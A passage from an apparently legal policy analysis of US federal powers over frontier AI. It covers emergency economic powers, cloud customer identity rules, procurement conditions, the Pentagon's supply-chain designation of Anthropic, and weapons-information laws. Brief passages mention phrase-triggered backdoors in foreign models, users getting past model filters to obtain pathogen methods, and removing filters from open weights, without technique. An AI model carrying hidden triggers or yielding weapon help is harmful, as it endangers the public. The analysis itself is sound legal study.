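The government would answer that people read, watch or listen to nearly everything on the list, while weights are purely functional, as the Institute for Law & AI describes them. If every useful file were exempt, the President couldn't stop a hostile state from selling malware to Americans, and it is hard to believe Congress wanted that. The government seems to have the better argument about weights, though the word "any" makes that argument far from certain to succeed.

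The exemption protects exports less than imports because it leaves out some exports that an older export control law restricted. Congress repealed the relevant sections of that law in 2018, and it is unclear whether the exemption also leaves out exports controlled under their replacement, the Export Control Reform Act.

Outputs such as essays and pictures look much more like informational materials, because people read or look at them. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June 2026 letter, claimed the exemption in its complaint, and the Harvard essay describes both Fable and its outputs as arguably covered. But Treasury's sanctions rules protect only materials that already exist. A model writes its answer after the customer asks, so Treasury could treat the answer as a custom service, like advice from a consultant.

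That limit appears in Treasury's regulations but not in the statute, and after *Loper Bright* a court would not have to accept it. A court that followed the TikTok rulings would probably protect ordinary text answers. The court would have much less reason to protect an AI agent that logs in to a foreign customer's network and changes the settings, because the customer is paying mostly for the work the agent does.

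### The proposed rule on foreign cloud customers

A foreign company that can't buy advanced American chips can rent them from an American cloud provider. In January 2021, Trump ordered Commerce to make providers identify their foreign customers, relying on the national cyber emergency declared in 2015 (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021, *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*). Biden's 2023 AI order added a requirement that providers report when a foreign customer trains a powerful model. Commerce proposed a rule covering both requirements on January 29, 2024.

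The text is in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). A provider would first determine whether a new customer and the people who control it, or own at least a quarter of it, are American. If they all are, the rule doesn't apply to the account. A foreigner therefore couldn't escape it just by setting up a company in Delaware. For foreign customers, the provider would have to:

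- collect names, addresses, payment details, contact information and the internet addresses used to reach the account;
- verify the customer's identity before opening the account;
- keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it;
- make sure that foreign resellers of its services run similar checks;
- report to Commerce when a foreign person uses the service to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

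Commerce could also restrict access for particular foreign people or countries. It left the technical definition of a reportable model for later. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from a Georgetown University research center, recommended a threshold based on computing power and warned that the rule would not cover foreign cloud providers. Customers who wanted to avoid questions could switch to one of them.

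The comment period closed on April 29, 2024 (Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024)), but Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order removed the instruction behind the training reports, but the identity checks also had a basis in Trump's own 2021 order. The proposal was fairly safe legally because it dealt with foreign customers and a threat from abroad, and most of it concerned identity checks, records and reports. Its power to restrict access was aimed at foreign people and countries, whose transactions the Act lets the President prohibit.

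Commerce has since used export control law for a related purpose. In mid-November 2026, it issued an interim rule requiring a license to supply advanced chips to foreign data centers that give Chinese and certain other companies large amounts of computing power. The threshold is the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Suppliers must ask whether the data center has such customers, and a refusal to answer is a warning sign (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)).

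WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether export law authorizes all of the rule's restrictions on remote access to these chips, since the rule departs from Commerce's earlier advice on cloud computing. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would be a firmer basis for regulating the rental of remote access, at least where an American provider or property under US jurisdiction is involved.

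### Technology from foreign adversaries

Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in May 2019, instead covers technology coming into the United States. It lets Commerce block transactions involving information and communications technology from companies owned by, controlled by or under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary such as China or Russia. The transaction must also pose a risk of sabotage to American technology, a risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.

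Commerce can start a review itself or on another agency's referral. If it finds a risk, it issues an initial decision, and the companies can respond or offer changes that would reduce the risk. After consulting other agencies, it makes a final decision to allow the transaction, allow it with conditions or prohibit it. In June 2024, Commerce used this procedure to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans. It also banned Kaspersky from providing updates, starting about 100 days after the decision.

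The final rule of December 2024 expressly covers AI. It treats electronic delivery as importation and applies to free services. Commerce also refused to exclude information in the public domain, an exclusion that could have exempted models anyone can download. The regulations were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile. They don't cover exports, which is one reason they would have been a poor basis for the June letter.

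Chinese open-weight models are the obvious target. By mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, and Alibaba's Qwen was the basis for about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face (National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). Alibaba, a Chinese company, designed the Qwen models, and downloading or using one in the United States is a transaction under the rule. Alibaba also has at least some interest in the models if it keeps the copyright.

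Proving the risk is harder, because a downloaded model on an American company's own servers need not send data to anyone, whereas a chatbot run from China can send Americans' data there. Commerce would need evidence of another danger, such as hidden behavior triggered by a phrase or a tendency to write insecure code for certain users. The developer's American customers could then raise the exemption, which should be stronger here than for exports because the exception for controlled exports doesn't apply to imports.

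A ban would also be hard to enforce against people who already have a copy, though Commerce could end most casual use by ordering American platforms and cloud companies to stop hosting the model. Conditions on using the model in power plants or phone networks would be easier to defend and enforce than a general ban.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have used Executive Order 13873 to ban an AI model. The October 2026 order against DeepSeek came from the Department of Homeland Security and applies only to civilian federal agencies' systems (The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026)).

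### How Congress can end an emergency

An emergency expires after a year unless the President renews it, which requires only a notice. The National Emergencies Act originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency without the President's approval. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can't take legal action of this kind without presenting it to the President. Two years later, Congress replaced the procedure with a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

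Congress therefore usually needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the President wants to keep. In 2019 it voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. The House's first attempt to override him failed 248 to 181, which was 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress ended the Covid emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

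Most emergencies continue for years. The one over Iran dates from 1979, and *House Document 119-13* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) records that Biden was still issuing orders under the 2015 cyber emergency in January 2025. An AI rule based on an emergency could therefore last that long without Congress approving it, though a President could end it in a day.

### What the Act can require of a developer

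| Duty | Possible use of the Act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Records of foreign customers and their training runs | Incidents with no foreign party |
| Test | A condition for selling to foreigners, or for using an adversary's model | American models sold to Americans |
| Secure | A ban on transferring weights to foreigners, with safeguards as a license condition | A general security standard |
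| Withhold | A ban on foreign sales, or on an adversary's model in the United States | Withdrawing an American model at home |

The Act gives the government clearer authority to require tests of a Chinese model than of an American one. But an American developer usually sells the same model at home and abroad, so tests required for foreign sales would also provide information about the domestic product. The developer could still release the model to Americans first and apply for a license to sell it abroad later. Requiring the tests before any release would prevent that, but it would also regulate domestic sales, which the Act doesn't cover.

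## Conditions on government contracts and the exclusion of suppliers

The emergency powers largely don't cover a developer that sells only to Americans, but such a developer may still want to sell to the government. The government can refuse to buy any model that hasn't passed a safety test, even without general power over AI. It runs into legal problems when it uses a contract to control models it isn't buying or to punish a supplier.

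### "Economical and efficient"

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act, is meant to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying goods and services. It lets the President prescribe policies he considers necessary for this purpose. Presidents have used it to impose conditions on contractors that Congress never enacted, such as a duty to check workers' immigration status.

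In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order by President Carter that denied large contracts to companies that broke his wage and price guidelines. The court required the order to have a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy or efficiency in government buying. It found one because lower wages and prices should reduce what the government pays, but it warned that its decision did not give the President unlimited authority.

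President Biden tested the limits of the Act in September 2021 by ordering contractors to follow federal Covid guidance. The guidance required vaccination for employees who worked on government contracts or at the same sites. The government argued that healthier workers would mean fewer delays and lower costs, and four appeals courts ruled on that argument.

| Court | Date | Mandate | Main reason |
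|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh Circuit | August 2022 | Probably unlawful | Congress had not clearly authorized it |
| Fifth Circuit | December 2022 | Probably unlawful | It raised a major question |
| Sixth Circuit | January 2023 | Probably unlawful | The Act is about efficient government buying, not efficient contractors |
| Ninth Circuit | April 2023 | Lawful | The nexus was close enough, and the major questions doctrine did not apply |

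Biden ended the mandate in May 2023, and the Ninth Circuit then vacated its decision because the dispute was over. The Supreme Court never settled the question. But the other three rulings don't bar every new condition. In 2025, the Fifth Circuit upheld a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers under the same Act.

### Testing every model, or only the one for sale

Suppose the President orders agencies to buy AI only from developers that give a federal evaluator access to every new frontier model 30 days before release, including models the government never buys. The government could argue that a developer whose untested model causes a disaster might collapse and stop serving its customers. The Ninth Circuit might have accepted that argument. The Sixth Circuit probably would not, because the requirement regulates how the developer runs its business and does little to improve how the government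 buys.

The clause would also delay products for the whole commercial market, whereas the vaccine mandate concerned people who worked on government contracts or alongside those who did. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits would therefore probably require clear authorization from Congress.

A clause that covers only the model being sold is much safer legally. Inspecting goods before accepting them is economical on any reading of the word, and an agency could require tests of the model in its specifications without a presidential order. The Pentagon already tests each new version of Anthropic's Claude before using it, according to undisputed evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

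The narrow clause would let a developer release a model to the public in March and submit it for federal testing in June. The government could close this gap by buying only models that it had tested before their public release. It could justify this rule by arguing that attackers will have studied any other model before agencies install it. That reason is plausible, but a court might suspect that the real aim was to control the public release.

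| Duty | For the model the government buys | For all the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Routine | Arguable if incidents cast doubt on the supplier's reliability |
| Test | Routine | Doubtful |
| Secure | Routine | Arguable if the models share systems or weights |
| Withhold | The agency can stop using it | Very doubtful |

A standard clause already requires defense contractors to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as the sample duty. Contract duties can also carry serious penalties. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment, for example by lying about a required test, can owe three times the government's losses.

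### What recent AI contracts ask for

The federal government's recent conditions for buying AI have mostly concerned data, content and permitted uses. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to bar vendors from training public models on non-public government data without permission. In July, President Trump's Executive Order 14319 required agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these principles and didn't fix the problem.

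In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to ask vendors for documents such as a summary of the model's training, limitations and test results. These documents would support part of the testing duty, but the guidance does not give the government early access to a model.

The neutrality order applies to models the government buys, which helps it legally because the government has wide freedom to decide what its own tools should produce. But in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving AIDS money adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the funded program. Requiring neutrality in every model a contractor sells would have a similar problem. A developer might still change its public model to avoid maintaining two versions, though it could often satisfy an agency by giving the government's copy different instructions.

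Later clauses limit the restrictions that developers can place on the government's use of their models. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. In March, the General Services Administration, which negotiates many civilian contracts, proposed similar terms. Under such a clause, a developer that considers its model too unreliable for a lawful use still can't forbid that use. The government has therefore used its buying power both to request information about models and to remove one kind of safeguard.

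### Two laws on supply-chain risk

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a company from certain contracts on security grounds. Two statutes authorize these designations, and they require similar findings but use different definitions.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
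| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
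| Notice to the company | None required in advance | Notice and a chance to respond, which can come afterwards if the need is urgent |

Under section 3252, the Secretary of Defense must consult procurement officials, make written findings and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered. Section 4713, which Congress enacted in 2018, also requires a joint recommendation from the agency's senior acquisition and information officials, based on a risk assessment. Companies can challenge section 4713 decisions directly in the D.C. Circuit.

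### The dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military had always included the two disputed limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Even so, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

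That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for such work and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. It offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth threatened to designate the company or use the Defense Production Act unless it agreed by 5 p.m. on February 27.

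Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In its March ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) gave the example of a company that would lose its defense work for using Claude in a customer service chatbot.

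Hegseth signed formal designations under both statutes on March 3. The next day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo justified the designations, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

### The ruling in California

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. On August 27 she ruled against the government on nearly every claim, though she said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

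Lin held that section 3252 is about hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in contract negotiations. She also found no sign that Hegseth had seriously considered milder measures, the simplest of which would have been to stop buying Claude.

Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly change a future model before delivery. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try that and that the Pentagon controls when it installs a new version.

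Hegseth's order to contractors was the easiest part of the case to decide, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it. Lin also held that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond before the designation, since the government had shown no emergency.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge to the other designation. On April 8, the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military decisions during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25, it upheld the designation 2–1.

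Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the word doesn't always imply bad intent, so the court looked at what the supplier does to the product, not its reasons. The majority also thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system using Claude might "fail to engage".

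Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

Henderson's reading seems better. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests it means something similarly hostile. On the majority's reading, every frontier developer manipulates its models, because all of them train models to refuse some requests. The required findings about necessity would then be the main limit on the power, and the court reviewed those findings generously. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court relied partly on past refusals by Claude that Anthropic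 had since resolved.

The two rulings are formally compatible because they concern different statutes, only one of which requires an adversary. They conflict much more directly on constitutional questions. The D.C. Circuit decided that prompt notice after the designation was enough and rejected the claim that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

### Punishment for speech or a failed negotiation

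To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show three things:

- it engaged in protected speech;
- the government's response would discourage an ordinary speaker from continuing;
- the speech was a substantial reason for that response.

The Supreme Court has applied First Amendment protection to government contractors since 1996, though courts usually balance that protection against the government's interests as a buyer. The government can also win by showing that it would have acted the same way without the contractor's speech.

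Lin found that Anthropic had proved retaliation. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI policy.

The government argues that the military can't depend on a tool whose maker reserves the right to overrule a lawful order. It told Lin that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for commanders. Michael repeated the government's argument on television in November, saying that Anthropic bars Claude from weapons development and that the Pentagon's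 suppliers are weapons developers (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

This is a good reason to buy from another company, and perhaps to keep Claude out of weapons that contractors build. It is a much weaker reason to label Anthropic a security threat, since the Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for about two years. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those terms may differ from Anthropic's in ways that matter to the Pentagon, but they make it harder to argue that such limits are dangerous in themselves.

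The D.C. Circuit's reading of the statute lets agencies influence any developer that wants their business. Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that no company can promise safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). An administration that wanted stricter safety could use the same statute to exclude a developer whose poor security would let a foreign spy tamper with its models. Such a case would fit the definition better than Anthropic's conduct did. But exclusion would affect only government work, so the developer could still sell the insecure model to everyone else.

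### The position in December 2026

The section 4713 designation remains in force, while Lin's ruling blocks the other measures. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By early December, the court did not appear to have ruled on the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

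Defense contractors must check their government work for direct and indirect uses of Claude and be careful about what they certify, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The designation doesn't bar them from using Claude in unrelated commercial work.

### Whether a developer can just say no

Contract conditions bind only companies that want the contract. A developer that dislikes a testing clause can give up federal sales and release its model untested. A large developer may lose little revenue by doing this. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, for example, was worth at most $100 million a year on average.

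Pressure on other customers makes refusal far more expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

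Anthropic made the estimate while trying to win a lawsuit, and the company survived, raising $81.3 billion in its stock market listing in November (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). But Lin had suspended the broadest measures within a month, so the listing is weak evidence of what a lasting boycott would have done. A smaller developer might not have been able to wait even that long.

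The narrower ban can also have effects beyond its legal limits. A contractor whose engineers use Claude for both military and commercial software has to keep the two separate and prove it, so it may find it easier to drop Claude altogether. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's boycott without a formal order, by denying future contracts to companies that work with Anthropic. A contractor that lost a bid this way would struggle to prove that its work with Anthropic was the reason.

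## Weapons and dangerous-materials laws that reach particular model outputs

Criminal law applies to a developer even if it gives up federal sales to avoid contract conditions. Several federal statutes make it a crime to help spread nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and none of them exempts AI companies. Each covers only one kind of danger, so none applies to a model that can hack into a bank but can't help anyone make weapons. Most also control materials, such as viruses and nerve agents, much more tightly than the knowledge needed to make them.

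### Restricted data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the main exception, because it controls information directly. Its central term is "restricted data", which covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The term excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

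Restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, while most government secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them. Lawyers therefore call restricted data "born secret". In an example from Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton student named John Aristotle Phillips designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information, and the government classified his work.

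The crime lies mostly in passing the data on. Section 2274, in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, sets two levels of punishment:

- up to life in prison for communicating restricted data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation;
- up to ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine for communicating it with "reason to believe" that someone will use it in either way.

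A separate offense covers current and former federal contractors and their employees. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, they may not knowingly communicate restricted data to an unauthorized person if they have reason to believe it is restricted. The government doesn't have to show that they expected any harm. Many frontier developers have had federal contracts, so this offense could apply to them, but the maximum penalty is a fine of $12,500.

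### When a model generates a weapon design

Suppose a model combines published physics papers into a correct design for part of a hydrogen bomb and gives it to a user. The design fits the statutory definition, even though no person wrote it and every source was public.

Under the Energy Department's rules, a model's answer may not automatically count as restricted data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) provides that new information that fits the definition is presumed classified until an official reviews it. But only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that private people generate without a government contract, and only in writing. A developer could argue that its model's answer was not restricted data until one of them classified it. The government could reply that the statute doesn't require this step,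 and that a design it has already classified stays classified when someone else works it out. That reply is strong for a known American design but weaker for a new one.

The developer's state of mind is a bigger obstacle to a prosecution. Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability, which seems too confident for a criminal case. They suggest that developers' public warnings about nuclear risks could help show "reason to believe", but a general warning that future models may be dangerous is weak evidence that a developer expected a particular answer to reach someone who would misuse it. A test report showing that the model reliably gives correct weapon designs to strangers would be much stronger evidence.

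### The limits of *United States v. Progressive*

The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens. In the leading example, *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned in 1979 to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources and interviews. The magazine sent the article to the Energy Department to check its accuracy, and the department offered to help rewrite the secret parts. The magazine refused, so the government sued.

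In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publishing a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. He found that the article explained concepts that were not public, though some of its information was. He wrote that it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, although it probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide. He accepted that courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional, but thought the risk of nuclear war put the article within a very narrow exception.

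The government abandoned the injunction after other publications printed the information, and the magazine ran the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so the decision is one trial judge's preliminary view and does not bind other courts.

It would also be harder to apply to a model. Warren could read the exact text, and the government wanted to delete only certain technical passages. A model's future answers don't exist yet, so the government would have to prove that releasing the model was about to cause an illegal disclosure. Even then, a court would probably rather order that nuclear weapons questions be blocked than keep the whole model off the market.

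Open-weight models are different because users can remove filters. Zhang and Henderson argue that the weights themselves might be restricted data if anyone can extract a weapon design from them. The government would have to act before the developer published the weights.

The Institute for Law & AI considered a more ambitious use of the Act. The Energy Department already issues permits for access to restricted data, and it could declare that models failing certain safety criteria are likely to produce such data and therefore need a permit. Using a system for handling secrets to license general-purpose software would invite a First Amendment challenge, and a court would probably also require clearer authorization from Congress.

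Testing for nuclear risks has so far been done by agreement. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to see whether its Claude models would reveal sensitive information (Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024)). The two later worked on a tool to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Developers have a practical reason to cooperate, because they can't easily check answers involving secret information by themselves. Energy Department rules forbid people with access to restricted data from confirming whether information in the open literature is accurate.

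### Biological and chemical weapons

In 1979, the Federation of American Scientists warned Judge Warren that genetic engineering might one day produce discoveries too dangerous to publish. Congress has never created a biological version of restricted data, and federal law instead focuses on who holds dangerous materials and why.

| Law | What it controls | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Select Agent Program | Possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins | Knowing possession without registration is a crime, even with no plan to use a weapon |
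| Biological weapons statute | Biological agents, toxins and delivery systems; help to a foreign state or organization | Knowledge and, for the main offense, a weapons purpose |
| Chemical weapons act | Chemical weapons; help to anyone | Knowledge |
| Section 842(p) of the criminal code | Teaching and information about weapons of mass destruction | Intent that someone use it for a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient will |

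Congress created the legal basis for today's Select Agent Program in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people. Laboratories must register with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or the Agriculture Department before they can hold a listed agent. A model contains no listed agent, so its developer doesn't need to register unless it also runs a laboratory that holds one.

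The main biological weapons offense covers agents and toxins "for use as a weapon". The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* defines that phrase to include developing or possessing them for anything other than protective, research or other peaceful purposes. The government therefore doesn't have to prove that the defendant planned a particular attack. The provision on assistance covers help to "a foreign state or any organization", but not to a person acting alone. A prosecutor could use the general federal law on aiding and abetting against someone who helped a lone attacker, but that law requires intent to help the crime succeed.

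The chemical weapons act is broader, since it bans knowingly helping "any person" in any way. But the Supreme Court read the act narrowly in *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which a woman had spread irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox. The Court held that Congress had not clearly meant to cover such a local crime. The act would much more clearly cover a nerve agent attack.

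Of these laws, Section 842(p) comes closest to regulating information itself. It covers information about making a weapon of mass destruction "in whole or in part", so an answer that explains one stage of production could qualify. The offense also depends on what the speaker intends or knows. In *United States v. Arthur*, the Fourth Circuit considered the part of the law that requires knowledge of the recipient's plans. According to passages reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the speaker must know of the plans at the time of the teaching, and learning of them a week later is not enough.

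### A developer that knows its safeguards fail

Suppose a developer's tests show that its filter fails in 2 percent of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. If 500 people each try once, about 10 will succeed. The developer can be almost certain that somebody will get through but doesn't know who.

That is probably not enough for criminal liability under these statutes. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack just by knowing that the Islamic State used their services and failing to stop it. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court rejected a claim that gun makers aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers, knowing that some broke the law. Both were civil cases under other statutes, but the Court relied on principles of aiding and abetting that also apply in criminal law.

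The case would be much stronger if an employee left a user's account open after reading a conversation in which the user described a planned attack. The developer would then know about a particular person's plan while continuing to supply the information. Prosecutors might also use the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats a person as knowing a fact if he believes it is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. It is less clear whether a company "knows" something that appears only in chat logs no employee has read.

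Advertising a model for weapons work would be better evidence of intent than any number of failed tests. Releasing a model with a known weakness looks more like recklessness or negligence. Victims might be able to sue for negligence under state law, but negligence is generally not enough for these federal offenses.

### Why the law punishes more than it tests

The biological and chemical weapons statutes give no agency the power to set standards for AI models and inspect compliance, which an agency usually needs to require testing. They are criminal statutes, under which a court decides after the fact whether a defendant committed a forbidden act with the required state of mind. A testing requirement would apply before anything had gone wrong, and to all companies regardless of how careful they are.

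Laws that base punishment on what a developer knew can discourage testing, because studying a model's biological abilities creates records that prosecutors could later use. Export controls add another deterrent, because sharing biological test results with foreign experts may require a license (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*).

When Congress passed the biological weapons act, it included a provision that nothing in the act is intended to restrain peaceful research. The act is therefore a poor basis for a general duty on people who develop models for medicine or biology.

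The government can sue to stop violations of the biological and chemical weapons laws, and under the chemical weapons law it can also sue to stop "preparation" for a violation. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that the government could use such lawsuits to block the release of a dangerous model, but found no precedent. The government would still have to prove that the developer was knowingly helping someone violate the law, or preparing to.

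The 2002 law behind the Select Agent Program requires HHS to establish security measures "to prevent access" to listed agents for use in terrorism. Some scholars argue that HHS could use it to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. That reading is plausible, since the DNA may let a customer build the agent. Extending it to a model that only explains how to build one would be a much bigger step. The Institute for Law & AI expected courts to reject an AI licensing system based on this law, and doubted that HHS had the expertise to oversee frontier models generally.

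### Security terms through foreign investment review

The government can impose duties beforehand more directly when a developer takes foreign money. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews certain foreign investments for national security risks. It can require the parties to accept security terms, and the President can block or undo the deal. The committee's authority comes from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which does not expire with the rest of that Act.

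Until 2018, CFIUS could review investments in American businesses only if they might give a foreigner control. Congress then let it review some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, generally only if the investor also gets a board seat, access to secret technical information or a role in important decisions. A foreigner who just buys a few shares on the stock market is not subject to review.

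If a foreign fund bought 8 percent of a frontier developer and got a board seat, CFIUS could ask the developer to keep model weights away from the fund, pay for outside security audits and report any breach. These terms would cover much of the sample security duty. The government has obtained far-reaching terms before. In 2025, it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel after the companies agreed to give the government a "golden share" with vetoes over decisions such as moving the headquarters.

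CFIUS can act only on risks that arise from the investment. It could readily justify restricting access to a model's weights, because a foreign director might steal them. A requirement to test whether the model could help an American terrorist would be much harder to justify, because that ability would be the same without the investor. The parties might agree to testing anyway to get their deal approved. A developer with no relevant foreign investment would have no such duty, even if its model were more dangerous.

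### Example: a working route to a listed pathogen

In a hypothetical case, a man in Ohio persuades a hosted model to give him a workable method for making a virus on the select agent list. The developer knew from testing that the model's filter sometimes failed. Nobody at the company saw the conversation.

| Law | The user | The developer | The decision to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select Agent Program | A crime once he knowingly possesses the virus without registration | No violation, since it holds no virus | No approval needed |
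| Biological weapons statute | A crime if he makes the virus for a weapon, or attempts to | Probably no violation without knowledge of his plan | An injunction is possible in theory |
| Section 842(p) | Reading the answer is not covered; teaching others may be | No violation without the required intent or knowledge | No duty to test |
| Export control | Depends on his nationality and the information | A possible violation if he is a foreign person | No general safety approval |
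| Foreign investment review | Not relevant | Must follow any security terms it has accepted | Covered only if those terms mention it |

The Atomic Energy Act doesn't apply to a virus, and the chemical weapons act would matter only if the user asked about a toxic chemical or a toxin such as ricin.

The user probably breaks no law by reading the method out of curiosity. But if he wants a weapon and orders the DNA and equipment, prosecutors could charge him with an attempt before he has made anything.

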